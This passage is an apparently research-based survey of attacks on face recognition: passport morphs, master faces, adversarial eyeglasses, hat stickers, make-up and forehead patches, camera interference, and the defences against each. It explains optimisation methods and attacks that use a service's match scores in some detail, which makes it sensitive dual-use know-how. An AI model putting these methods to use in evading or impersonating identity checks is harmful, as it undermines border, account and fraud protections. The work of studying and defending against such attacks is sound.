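Two strangers typically score about 0 against each other, so their morph scores 0.71 against each of them, an angle of 45 degrees. If two people looked alike and scored 0.2, their morph would score 0.77 against each of them.

A live picture scores below 1, say 0.7, even against an unmorphed passport photograph. If the causes of the difference, such as age or lighting, are unrelated to the second person, the live picture will score about 0.7 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5 against the morph, still well above a threshold of 0.35. Real morphs score lower than this, because averaging two pictures doesn't exactly average their embeddings.

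A better matcher doesn't remove the problem. It gives higher scores to two pictures of one person and lower scores to strangers, but the morph stays roughly halfway between two people. Lower scores for strangers also let an operator reduce the threshold without raising the false match rate (FMR), which makes the morph more likely to match. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would stop the morph in the example, but it would also reject genuine travellers whose passport photographs are so out of date that they score below 0.6.

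NIST measures this weakness as the share of morphs that match both of the people in them. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *FRVT MORPH*, compared it with the share of genuine pairs that a matcher rejects, at an FMR of 1 in 10,000:

| Matcher | Morphs that matched both people | Genuine pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| visteam-003 | 39% | 1.2% |
| cybercore-002 | 24% | under 1% |
| tinkoff-001 | 11% | 2.4% |
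| visteam-001, designed to resist morphs | 4.8% | 11.2% |

The morph-resistant matcher turned away about one genuine traveller in nine, which would be hard to accept at an airport. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that in May 2026 Mei Ngan of NIST showed results for matchers from five leading developers. Over seven years these matchers had come to make far fewer ordinary errors, but their resistance to morphs had improved little or not at all. NIST hopes that work on telling twins apart will help, since a matcher that could distinguish two nearly identical faces should also distinguish a person from a blend.

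Human checks are a weak fallback. In a study presented at the same workshop, untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of 50/50 blends as pictures of the fraudster, and telling people about morphs improved the result by only 10%. Other studies found that professionals did no better than the public. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports the speaker's suggestion to staff border desks with people who are naturally good at comparing unfamiliar faces. A careful fraudster picks an accomplice of the same sex and of similar age and race, or a sibling, so that each can plausibly claim to be the only person in the picture.

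### Detection with one picture or two

A passport office that receives a photograph by post or upload may have nothing to compare it with, so a detector may have to work from that image alone. Single-image detectors look for traces of blending, such as odd edges around the irises and nostrils or abrupt changes in skin texture. Forgers can retouch these traces, and printing and rescanning the picture hides more of them. Many countries' passport offices routinely scan printed photographs.

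Early results were poor. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when allowed to flag only 1% of genuine photographs. The exception was the University of Bologna's detector, which missed 5% of morphs made with the university's own technique. It missed many more of the same morphs after they were printed and scanned, and most of the other detectors flagged scanned photographs whether or not they were morphs.

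Single-image detectors still depend heavily on having seen similar morphs in training. NIST reported in August 2025 that the best ones could catch up to 100% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate if they had been trained on morphs from the same program. On morphs from an unfamiliar program, accuracy could fall to well below 40%. The lower figure matters more because an attacker can choose a new program. A team at the University of Ljubljana trained a detector on simulated traces of blending instead of actual morphs, and found that it coped better with new kinds of morph.

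At a border gate there is a second picture that officials can trust, because the gate has just taken it. Differential detectors compare it with the passport photograph. In the ideal geometry, one can subtract from the passport embedding m the part that points towards the live face a:

r = m − (m · a) a

In a morph, the remainder r points towards the second person, while in a genuine photograph it reflects ageing, lighting and similar differences. The length of r alone can't distinguish the two, because an ideal morph and a genuine photograph that scores 0.7 both have a remainder of length 0.71. The detector therefore has to learn which kinds of difference indicate another person, and an old photograph or plastic surgery can cause errors.

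Because these detectors rely on identity rather than the marks of a particular program, they work better on new morphs. On a set of 323 high-quality morphs made by hand, no detector that NIST had tested by September 2019 caught any at a 1% false alarm rate. Two years later, the best one missed 98.5%. By November 2022, a differential detector from the German company secunet missed only 35.7%, but it missed all of them at a 0.1% false alarm rate. In figures from 2025, the best differential detectors caught 72% to 90% of morphs, depending on the morphing program, again at a 1% false alarm rate.

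As with liveness checks, false alarms far outnumber catches when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million travellers carried morphed passports, a detector that catches 72% of morphs with a 1% false alarm rate would flag 72 of them and about 10,000 honest travellers. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, the evaluation's current results page, last updated in January 2026, compares detectors at a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%, which would still mean about 3,000 false alarms. Ngan has suggested running detectors in the background for now and investigating flagged cases afterwards.

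In the 2025 guide, Ngan and Grother suggest that an agency might set the threshold so that its staff can review each day's alarms, and that a gate might skip the morph check for passports from countries that take the photographs themselves. An investigator with a flagged picture can look for scars, moles or ear shapes that don't fit the traveller, read the file's metadata, or compare fingerprints if the passport holds them. A match score between the usual range for one person and the usual range for strangers is another warning sign, although ageing can also produce it.

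When someone renews a passport, the passport office already has older photographs of them. It can compare the new picture with these using a differential detector, or search its whole database with the new picture. An unmorphed picture should bring up the applicant's own earlier photographs with very high scores, while a morph tends to bring up one or both contributors with scores that are high but noticeably lower. In 2022, Ngan and colleagues found the database search promising for renewals but ineffective for new applicants who weren't in the database.

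Researchers are also trying to undo the blend with demorphing programs, which use the suspect picture and a live one to reconstruct the accomplice's face. NIST has added a track to test these programs. A successful reconstruction would alert investigators to the blend and give them a lead on the accomplice. Other groups use short videos from border gates instead of a single live picture, so that the detector can give less weight to blurred frames. A 2026 competition for these video-based detectors drew 24 valid entries with promising results, but the organisers want larger datasets.

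### Taking the photograph at the passport office

Morph detection is necessary only because applicants supply their own pictures. If an official takes the photograph during the application, the applicant cannot submit a morph, and NIST considers this the most effective defence. Norway and Sweden were already doing this by 2022, and Germany planned to follow in 2025.

The main drawback is that applicants have to travel. To reduce travel, Ngan and Grother suggest letting trained and vetted photographers in town halls or post offices take the picture and send it straight to the agency. An unattended photo booth can also take and send the picture if it protects the file cryptographically and prevents applicants from uploading their own. But the booth needs liveness detection, since an applicant could hold up a tablet that displays a morph.

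Live capture protects only the passports issued under it. Older passports remain valid for years, and a border gate has to accept passports from countries that still let applicants post their photographs. Differential detection at the border will be useful as long as gates have to accept either kind.

### Master faces

To make a morph, an attacker needs a picture of each person it is meant to match. A master face is meant to match many people the attacker has never seen, much as a very common password opens many accounts.

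Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, searched for faces that match many people using StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. An evolutionary algorithm varied the numbers, kept the faces that matched the most people and varied those again. Fewer than ten of the resulting faces together matched over 40% of the people in LFW, a standard collection of face photographs, on three leading matchers. Nine random faces would match at most about 0.9% of people at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

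A month later, Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) offered an explanation for master faces in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*. Matchers spread people unevenly over the embedding space, and a master face probably comes from a crowded region. In their simulated presentation attacks, the master faces generally still matched several people.

The early results didn't hold up well outside their original laboratory settings. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) criticised them for relying on older matchers and small test sets. Master faces made on one matcher and used on another worked about as well as ordinary strangers' faces. An extended version of the first study, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), added newer matchers, a more racially diverse test set and faces that fooled a 2D and a 3D matcher together. But a real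 attacker rarely has a copy of the matcher, and the accepted view became that without one, master faces work no better than chance.

Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, a paper for the CCS security conference in November 2026, reopened the question. They stopped searching among the pictures that a generator can make and looked for the best positions in the embedding space first. Around every embedding z there is a cap, the part of the sphere close enough to z to match it. With Q tries, the attacker wants Q caps that together contain as many people as possible:

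maximise over z₁, …, z_Q: Pr[ t lies in at least one of the caps around z₁, …, z_Q ]

Here t is the embedding of a randomly chosen enrolled person. If people were spread evenly, any Q caps that didn't overlap would be equally good, but people cluster, so some caps contain many more than others. Choosing the Q caps that together contain the most people is a maximum coverage problem. Finding the exact best answer takes too long in general, so a greedy method is used instead. It takes the cap with the most people in it, then the one that adds the most people not yet covered, and so on. Among a fixed list of candidate caps, this always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

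To do this for a matcher they couldn't inspect, Paik and colleagues assumed that the target company uses a commercial matching service that anyone can buy. Such services return similarity scores, and with enough scores an attacker can work out where the embeddings lie relative to one another. The orientation of the whole arrangement remains unknown, just as you can't tell which way is north from a table of distances between towns. The attacker hardly needs the orientation, because a cap that contains 30 people contains the same 30 after any rotation. Paik and colleagues then generated faces to fit the chosen positions.

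They tested the faces on open-source matchers, including one called ElasticFace, and on Amazon's commercial service, with photographs from LFW and a second collection, CASIA-WebFace. These are the chances of matching one enrolled person at an FMR of 1 in 100,000:

| Matcher and test set | Tries | Random faces | Master faces | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace, LFW | 5 | 0.008% | 0.076% | 9.5 times |
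| ElasticFace, LFW | 10 | 0.017% | 0.049% | 2.9 times |
| ElasticFace, LFW | 30 | 0.050% | 0.211% | 4.2 times |
| ElasticFace, CASIA-WebFace | 30 | 0.062% | 0.285% | 4.6 times |
| Amazon, LFW | 30 | 0.041% | 0.114% | 2.8 times |
| Amazon, CASIA-WebFace | 30 | 0.045% | 0.153% | 3.4 times |

The headline gain of 9.5 times therefore corresponds to a success rate of 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300. It also looks unreliable, because ten faces matched fewer people than five in the same test, which suggests that both results depend on only a few matches. The gains at 30 tries are more reliable, since 0.285% of the 10,572 people in CASIA-WebFace is about 30 people. With 30 tries, the chance of getting into a given account is between 1 in 350 and 1 in 880. Paik and colleagues also report results for the settings that worked best, which probably makes the attack look slightly more effective than it is.

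These odds are poor for an attacker who wants one particular account, but much better for one who would accept any account. Suppose each of 1,000 employees can open a door by face, and their chances of a match are independent. At the highest rate in the table, the probability that 30 tries would match at least one employee is 1 − (1 − 0.00285)^1000, or 94%. With 30 random faces, it would be 46%.

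Some of the gain doesn't depend on access to the service. Paik and colleagues also fitted master faces to their own matcher and tested them on the others. In 30 tries on CASIA-WebFace, these untailored faces matched 0.284% of people on ElasticFace, about as many as the tailored ones. On Amazon's service they matched 0.057%, barely more than random faces. So the earlier finding that master faces don't work on matchers they weren't fitted to seems to hold for some modern matchers but not others.

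Paik and colleagues tested the faces as digital files and didn't present them to a camera or attack a working system. A printed or displayed master face would still have to pass a liveness check. Most of the faces they show look like white men but matched women and people of other races, so a person looking at the pictures would not have guessed whom they matched.

### A different face with the same identity

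Most of the same researchers, at Hanyang University in Seoul, had already taken that mismatch further in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025). They set out to make a picture that a matcher identifies as a chosen person although it visibly shows someone else, for instance a person of the other sex.

The method relies on a conjecture about how matchers arrange faces. Embeddings of length 1 lie on a sphere in d dimensions, and Kim and colleagues propose that faces sharing an attribute, such as being female, fill a smaller sphere inside it that spans only k dimensions, as the equator does on a globe. To test this, they found the main directions in which the embeddings of men, women, white people and Black people vary, combined those directions and turned the results back into pictures, which kept the attribute. These examples support the conjecture but don't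 prove it, though the attack based on it works.

The remaining question is how far a random target is from the nearest point on such a subsphere. Rotate the axes so that the subsphere uses the first k coordinates. The squares of a random embedding's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d. Projecting onto the subsphere's dimensions keeps k coordinates and drops the rest, so the squared length of what remains averages k/d. That length is also the cosine of the angle θ between the embedding and the nearest point on the subsphere. Hence

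E[cos² θ] = k/d

With k = 128 and d = 512, the expected squared cosine is 1/4, which gives a cosine of about 0.5 and an angle of about 60 degrees. This is within the 70 degrees (a cosine of 0.342) that Kim and colleagues give as the loosest angle many matchers accept. Across targets, the squared cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.027, so the threshold, 0.342² ≈ 0.117, is almost five standard deviations below the average. If the conjecture holds and targets are spread evenly, then for almost any man there is a woman's face close enough to match his.

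At the default threshold on Amazon's service, up to 93.87% of the generated pictures both matched the target and showed the chosen attribute. At the strict threshold that Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the highest rate in the same tests was 13.7%. A separate test on celebrity photographs reached 99.2% at the default threshold and 41% at the strict one.

The attack needed a photograph of the target and the service's similarity scores between that photograph and 100 prepared faces, as well as scores for the prepared faces against one another. Kim and colleagues also used their own matcher and a network that turns embeddings back into pictures. None of the comparisons depended on the result of an earlier one, so software designed to detect step-by-step probing would have little to detect. In the hardest test, the success rate for male faces fell from 93.87% to 0.01% without the scores.

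Kim and colleagues then tried the idea on three dating apps. They made false profile pictures from their own selfies, in some cases showing a person of a different sex, and took the apps' live face check themselves. All three apps gave them verification badges. As with a morphed passport, a real person was checked against a false reference picture. A romance scammer could use such a badge to make an invented person look trustworthy.

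### Defences

If a face recognition service returns only "match" or "no match", attackers lose the scores that both attacks on Amazon's service used. A company that uses the service for its login can't achieve this by hiding scores from its own users, because an attacker can get them by becoming a customer of the same service. The service would have to withhold scores from all customers, including those who need them to choose a threshold. Kim and colleagues also suspect that returning only decisions could conflict with European rules on explaining automated decisions. As a compromise, the service could add random noise to the scores. Paik and colleagues expect this to hinder their attack considerably, since errors in converting Amazon's scores already seem to have reduced its gain, but they did not measure the effect. Noise would not stop master faces that were made using another matcher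 and also work on this one.

Limiting failed attempts reduces the success rate of master faces roughly in proportion to the number of tries allowed. On ElasticFace and CASIA-WebFace, five tries succeeded against 0.04% of people and 30 tries against 0.285%. NIST's limit of 50 consecutive failures would allow all 30. An attacker can also spread the tries over many accounts unless the operator limits attempts by device or network. A morph, or a picture generated for one target, may need only one try.

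Stricter thresholds shrink the region that each face can match. On Amazon's service, tightening the false match rate (FMR) from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 cut the success of 30 master faces on CASIA-WebFace from about 1% to 0.15%. For the subsphere attack, a match at threshold τ requires roughly k ≥ dτ². With d = 512 dimensions, raising τ from 0.342 to 0.5 more than doubles the minimum k, from 60 to 128. Existing matchers would reject many genuine users at such settings. Kim and colleagues trained a matcher for a higher threshold from the start, and their attack succeeded over 80% less often against it, but the matcher remains a proof of concept.

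A second factor is the surest protection for an account, because a master face is of little use without the owner's phone or security key. It doesn't help when the attacker is the rightful holder of the second factor, like the criminal in the 2014 story, who carries a genuine passport, or the dating-app impostor, who verifies an account on their own phone. In those cases the operator has to control where the reference picture comes from, as passport offices do when they take the photograph themselves. A dating app could do the same by taking one profile picture during the live check and showing it next to the badge.

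## Printed patterns and small pixel changes that mislead face recognition, from 2016

In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues showed in *Accessorize to a Crime* that someone standing in front of a camera could mislead a face recognition network by wearing spectacles with a printed pattern. They computed a coloured pattern, printed it on glossy paper for about 22 cents and stuck it to real frames. The pattern covered about 6% of the face picture, whereas a morph or a master face replaces the whole picture. The wearer's own face stays in view, so a liveness check would still find real skin, blinking and a pulse.

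Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera, moving their heads slightly. They attacked two networks that they had trained themselves, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Both networks picked the likeliest name from a fixed list instead of comparing embeddings. The targets for impersonation were random. These are the shares of pictures in which each attack succeeded:

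| Wearer | Network | Evasion | Impersonation | Impersonation with a minimum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| B | 10 people | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| C | 10 people | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| A | 143 people | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 people | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| C | 143 people | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column counts only pictures in which the network's confidence in the target reached a level an operator might demand. At that level, the networks still recognised about 92% of genuine pictures. Wearer C needed larger frames, which covered 10% of the picture, against the smaller network. C was the only person in that network's training set who wore glasses, so the network had probably learned to associate glasses with C.

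Evasion therefore worked for every wearer, but the success of impersonation depended heavily on which wearer was paired with which target. The conditions also favoured the attackers, who had full knowledge of both networks. A system that chooses among ten names is easier to fool than a matcher with a false match rate of one in a million.

### What a printed pattern has to survive

On a computer, Sharif and colleagues could mislead a network every time by changing the pixels of the whole face by an average of 1.7 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. But when they printed and scanned such a pattern, the process itself introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, over 13 times as much. A physical attack needs larger changes, and it needs them in a place where the attacker can wear them. For impersonation, they solved

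minimise over r: Σ loss(f(x + r), t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

where the sum runs over a set of photographs x of the wearer. The network is f, the target person is t and the change to the picture is r. The loss is small when the network gives the target a high probability. For evasion, the attacker replaces it with minus the loss for the wearer's own name. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how much the other two terms count.

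The change r is zero everywhere except on the frames. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write this confinement with a mask M, which is 1 where the accessory sits and 0 elsewhere:

x_adv = (1 − M) · x + M · p

Inside the mask, the printed pattern p completely replaces the picture. The attacker leaves most of the pixels unchanged, but can change the rest as much as the printer allows.

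TV stands for total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(r) = Σ √( (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

Keeping the differences between adjacent pixels small produces smooth patches of colour. A camera is unlikely to capture sharp differences accurately, and smooth patterns also look less suspicious.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer can't produce. For a pixel of colour c, it is the product of the distances |c − q| to each printable colour q, so it is zero if c equals any of them and grows as c moves away from them all. Sharif and colleagues photographed a printed colour chart and used 30 representative colours from it.

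The last difficulty is that the camera never sees the same view twice. Summing over many photographs finds a pattern that works on all of them together, and at every step the program also shifted and tilted the frames slightly. The general version of this idea is called expectation over transformation:

maximise over r: E[ P(t | g(x + r)) ]

Here g is a random transformation, such as a change of angle, distance or brightness, E is the average over these transformations, and P is the probability that the network classifies the image as the target. In practice, the program draws a batch of random views, computes the gradient for each and changes the pattern in the average direction. Changes that help in one view and hurt in another cancel out, so mainly the parts of the pattern that work across views remain.

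### Hats, make-up and masks

In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) applied the method to ArcFace, which compares embeddings as real matchers do. They printed a rectangular sticker and put it on a hat just above the eyes. A flat sticker bends round the forehead, so their program curved the sticker's image along a parabola and tilted it before pasting it onto the wearer's photograph. The program then minimised the sum of the sticker's total variation and the cosine similarity between the altered photograph's embedding and the wearer's own. They dropped the printability term because it made no difference.

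Ten people each wore a sticker made for them. In most cases the sticker lowered the similarity score by more than 0.5, and for nine of the ten the score ended below 0.2, too low for a match at ordinary thresholds. The two smallest drops were for children under ten, whose scores were lower to begin with. When four of the wearers tried other lighting and head positions, the stickers still worked, though less well as the head tilted back and less of the sticker showed. Many of the patterns looked like raised eyebrows. Komkov and Petiushko suspect that the program generated eyebrows because they matter greatly for recognition, and put them on the sticker because it could change nothing else.

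*Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) applies the pattern as make-up. Working by hand in virtual make-up software, researchers added make-up to a photograph of each person, on whichever part of the face most influenced a recognition network. They stopped as soon as the network no longer recognised the person, to keep the result natural. A make-up artist then copied the make-up onto the person's real face for a test on live video.

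Later designs aim for one pattern that works for everybody. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* that a fabric face mask from an earlier study lowered ArcFace's average similarity by 0.554. Their own design is a grey forehead patch. They built it without gradients, by adding random soft blobs and keeping whichever lowered ArcFace's similarity score most, over roughly 10,000 queries. Ten people wore the patch while walking towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames. FaceNet, which the team had not used in the design, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

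The higher rate on the unseen network mostly reflects how fragile FaceNet is, so it is not strong evidence of transfer. In digital tests on the LFW photographs, pasting a stranger's forehead onto the wearer's face misled FaceNet 68% of the time and ArcFace only 6%. Kaznacheev and colleagues also do not report how often the networks misidentified the ten people without the patch.

### A phone screen in front of a real camera

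Few experiments have attacked complete products. Wang and colleagues cite 26 works for laboratory tests, in which researchers photograph the wearer and run the picture through a matcher themselves, but only four for tests on finished systems such as phone unlocking or payment apps. Simulations are a poor substitute for real tests. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) found that their simulations overestimated how well painted privacy patterns worked on real faces.

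Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested a commercial face recognition camera whose software they could not inspect. Five volunteers held a phone displaying a pattern near their mouths, and each tried five personal patterns five times. The best version prevented correct recognition in 56% of attempts, while three older methods, also shown on the phone, did so in 24% to 28%. The camera still detected a face, so the failure was in the matching.

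On the real camera, the version without the smoothness term did worse, at 48%, although Leonenkova and colleagues had expected a screen, unlike a printer, to make the term unnecessary. Smoothness may therefore help a pattern survive the camera's lens and processing, or help it work on an unfamiliar network, as well as making it printable.

The attack achieves only evasion, so at a locked door it can only keep an authorised person out. It would matter more against a camera that searches a crowd for wanted people, where nobody asks passers-by to lower their phones.

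### Matchers the attacker has never seen

An attacker who can't inspect the target matcher computes the pattern on a substitute network and hopes that it also works on the target. Komkov and Petiushko found that their stickers lowered the scores of other networks too, but by less than on the network they were computed for. Gradient steps exploit anything that raises the substitute's loss, including quirks that no other network shares.

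Computing an attack on a substitute model makes impersonation less reliable than evasion. In 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any template is about 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512 ≈ 0.044, so a threshold of 0.35 is eight standard deviations away. Almost any large change to a face's embedding therefore moves it out of its own match region, but hardly any moves it into the region of one chosen person. An attack computed on a substitute moves the embedding in a slightly wrong direction, which often doesn't matter for evasion but usually makes impersonation fail.

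The software around the matcher can also hinder an attack. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, kept the same ArcFace model and changed only the program that finds and crops the face. With one evasion method, pictures prepared for the MediaPipe detector's crop succeeded every time with that crop, but only 22% of the time with OpenCV's. Pictures prepared for OpenCV's crop succeeded 95% of the time with MediaPipe's. How the software shrank the picture made little difference. Varying the crop and the resizing during the attack raised success by up to 27%.

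Several other methods improve transfer:

- Attacking several substitutes at once. The program minimises the sum of their losses, so a change that works on only one of them counts for less. Leonenkova and colleagues used three.
- Momentum. Each step follows a running average of past gradients, gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L, where μ sets how much the past counts. This smooths out directions that help only briefly.
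- Avoiding fine grain. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) restricted the changes to broad and medium-sized patterns. Against one unseen model, a momentum attack's success rose from 17% to 79%.

Pixel changes designed to mislead one face recognition model have also misled commercial services since at least 2020, when the photographs are submitted as digital files. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* (2020) tested services on pairs of photographs from LFW, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Altering the photographs reduced Microsoft's accuracy from 98% to 71% and that of the Chinese service Face++ from 97% to 74%.

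Newer attacks redraw the face with image generators instead of adding noise. Two of them, *DiffAM* (2024) and *Adv-CPG* (2025), are designed for privacy and try to make the result resemble a chosen other person. The Chinese service Face++ rated that resemblance at an average of about 70 out of 100 for *DiffAM* and 77.5 for *Adv-CPG*. Aliyun, another Chinese service, gave averages of about 50 and 63. The two tests used partly different photographs, and an average score doesn't show how many pictures would pass a given threshold. *Adv-TGD* (2026) and *DiffAttack* (2026) both compute the picture on three open models and test it on a fourth from the same familiar set, which is easier than testing it on an unknown product.

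Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++ without relying on transfer, adjusting digital eyeglass frames according to the confidence scores it returned. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, after 25 to 134 queries on average. Face++ had only ten people to choose from, though, and nobody wore the frames. A query limit wouldn't have stopped such short attacks, but it would make the forehead patch, which took 10,000 queries to develop, slow and expensive to produce.

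### Interference with the camera's electronics

Another attack disturbs the signal inside the camera and leaves the face unchanged. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) held a copper loop close to an unmodified Samsung phone and sent a radio signal through it. The signal disrupted the timing of the sensor's pixel readout, and coloured vertical bars appeared across the picture. As in their ghost attack, they filmed faces on a laptop screen, this time of 50 people, and ran seven matchers on the videos.

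The main effect was that matchers rejected genuine pairs, at rates that varied widely. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the commercial matcher VeriLook went from rejecting none to rejecting 22%. A matcher built on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, went from under 1% to 100%. Three older or smaller matchers rejected only two or three percentage points more, well within the spread of the results, and two large matchers trained with ArcFace's method rejected none. Fitzsimmons and Czajka recommend that method as the best defence. But the training method alone doesn't explain the result, because one of the affected matchers also used it and was much smaller than the two unaffected ones.

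The interference did not let anyone impersonate a chosen person, but some disturbed faces matched someone else in the set. With the matcher VGG-Face, this happened to 14% of people at a false match rate of 0.1%, 30% at 1% and 96% at 5%. Chance could explain much of this. If each face is compared with 49 strangers at a false match rate of 5%, the probability of at least one match is 1 − 0.95⁴⁹, or 92%, even without an attack.

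The rejection figures also have a weakness, because they come from comparing frames of the same disturbed video with each other. A real system compares a new picture with a clean one stored at enrolment, and the bars could disrupt that comparison more.

### Defending the matcher

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition that tested five teams' defences against the same attacks. Some teams built detectors for altered pictures, and others built matchers meant to withstand them. The organisers computed the subtle attacks on a public ArcFace model and relied on them transferring to other models. They also included two crude attacks, a grid of black lines over the face and visible corruption of the pixel values.

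The three approaches to a resistant matcher gave these results (the first row is the equal error rate on unaltered pictures, and the others are the shares of attacks that succeeded):

| | Blurring the picture | Cleaning it with a denoising network | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors without an attack | 4% | 13% | 39% |
| Subtle changes, impersonation | 6% | 11% | 47% |
| Subtle changes, evasion | 14% | 21% | 41% |
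| Patch-like changes, impersonation | 20% | 14% | 47% |
| Patch-like changes, evasion | 41% | 28% | 41% |
| Grid of black lines, evasion | 71% | 73% | 54% |
| Corrupted pixel values, evasion | 82% | almost 100% | 95% |

Each team used a different network, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the defence. The adversarially trained matcher was wrong on 39% of unaltered pairs, which makes it too inaccurate to be useful, however well it resists attacks. Evasion was again easier than impersonation. The crude attacks beat every team's system, but a person looking at the picture would notice them at once.

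**Adversarial training** has done better elsewhere. In the 2020 transfer study, a model trained this way scored 99.6% on ordinary LFW pairs and 82% on the altered ones, compared with 71% on the altered pairs for Microsoft. But LFW is easy, and adversarial training reduced accuracy more in a harder test. In *Face-Off* (2020), accuracy on part of a larger collection fell by 11.9 percentage points. The 82% is also optimistic, because the attackers in the transfer study hadn't adapted to the defended model. They could have switched from faint noise to something like spectacle frames.

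**Cleaning the input** by blurring it removes fine patterns, and this worked well in the challenge against attackers who didn't expect it. An adaptive attacker can include the blur in the calculation. LowKey, one of the three attacks that Croft and colleagues tested, already pushes both the altered picture and a blurred copy of it away from the original, so blurring no longer undoes the attack. A denoising network is no safer in principle, since an attacker can compute gradients through it too. Filtering also loses detail, although the challenge didn't measure how much each filter reduced accuracy.

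**Detecting the alteration** leaves the matcher unchanged. The winning detector in the challenge missed 0.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean pictures. Another wrongly flagged only 0.4% of clean pictures but missed 8.7% of attacks, largely because it was poor at spotting the grid, which its training hadn't covered. None of these detectors was tested against an attacker who knew about it. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), a follow-up to the spectacles study, treats the attack as a calculation that can include further goals, and lowering a detector's suspicion score could be one of them. Worn patches are also harder to detect because honest people wear patterned masks, hats and thick glasses. A border officer can ask them to take these off, which isn't possible with a street camera.

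**Ensembles** combine several matchers. If the system averages their scores, an attacker can treat the group as one larger network, and attackers already compute their patterns on groups of substitute models. Requiring every matcher to agree makes impersonation harder but evasion easier, since misleading one matcher is enough to prevent a match. It can also reject more genuine users. Three matchers that each reject 1% of them could together reject up to 3%.

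**Certified bounds** are the only defence with a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, the system adds strong random noise to many copies of the picture and takes a majority vote on whether they match. If a share p of noisy copies would give the winning answer, no change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can reverse the vote. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guarantee covers changes up to a length of 0.58.

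An adaptive attacker can't break this guarantee but can make changes too large for it to cover. Changing all 37,632 values of an aligned face by 2/255 is barely visible, yet the change has a length of 1.5. Spectacle frames that change 6.5% of the values by a fifth of the full range produce a change with a length of about 10. Extending the guarantee that far would take noise so strong that little of the face would remain visible. Even noise with σ = 0.25 causes typical errors of 64 brightness steps per pixel, which would make it hard to maintain a strict false match rate.

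Other certificates are designed for patches. The system covers one part of the picture at a time and accepts a match only if every covered version gives the same match. A patch that fits under one of the covers can't cause a false match, because the version that hides it shows only the attacker's real face. But the matcher must recognise genuine users with any part of the face missing, including the eyes.

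### Why criminals have rarely needed this

Few known crimes have involved any of these methods. The usual explanation is that simpler attacks have been good enough, rather than that the danger is mostly academic. A printed photograph unlocks most of the phone models that Which? has tested, and smugglers have used blended passport photographs to get passengers through automated gates. Biometric Update's *Youverse-run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low-tech attacks* reports that simple, low-cost attacks exposed weaknesses even in a competition devoted to adversarial examples.

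That reply is convincing for impersonation, because a victim would usually notice the theft and the results on strict matchers are still weak. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence about evasion, because when a wanted person walks past a camera unrecognised, there is no failed login or stolen money to investigate. Attacks are also starting to require less skill. Leonenkova and colleagues built a website that turns an uploaded portrait into a set of personal patterns within an hour, ready to show on a phone.

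## Attacks on depth cameras and 3D face recognition, from 2017

Attacks that use photographs, screens or printed patterns work by controlling the colours that reach a camera. In November 2017 Apple began selling the iPhone X, whose face unlock, Face ID, also measures the shape of the face. MacDailyNews (2017) quoted Apple's explanation that depth information "isn't found in print or 2D digital photographs". A printed photograph of the owner is flat, so an attacker has to build something with the right shape or falsify the depth measurement.

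### How a depth camera recovers shape

A structured-light camera projects a pattern of infrared dots onto the face and photographs them from slightly to one side. Because of the different angle, a dot on a nearer surface appears shifted sideways:

Δx = L · f · (1/d_ref − 1/d)

Here d is the distance to the surface and d_ref is the distance at which the factory recorded the pattern on a flat surface. L is the gap between projector and camera, f is the focal length in pixels, and Δx is the shift from the recorded pattern. The camera measures Δx for every dot and solves for d. Suppose L is 30 mm, f is 600 pixels, a cheek is 400 mm away and the tip of the nose is 375 mm away. Their shifts then differ by 30 × 600 × (1/375 − 1/400) = 3 pixels. On a flat photograph facing the camera, all the shifts would be the same.

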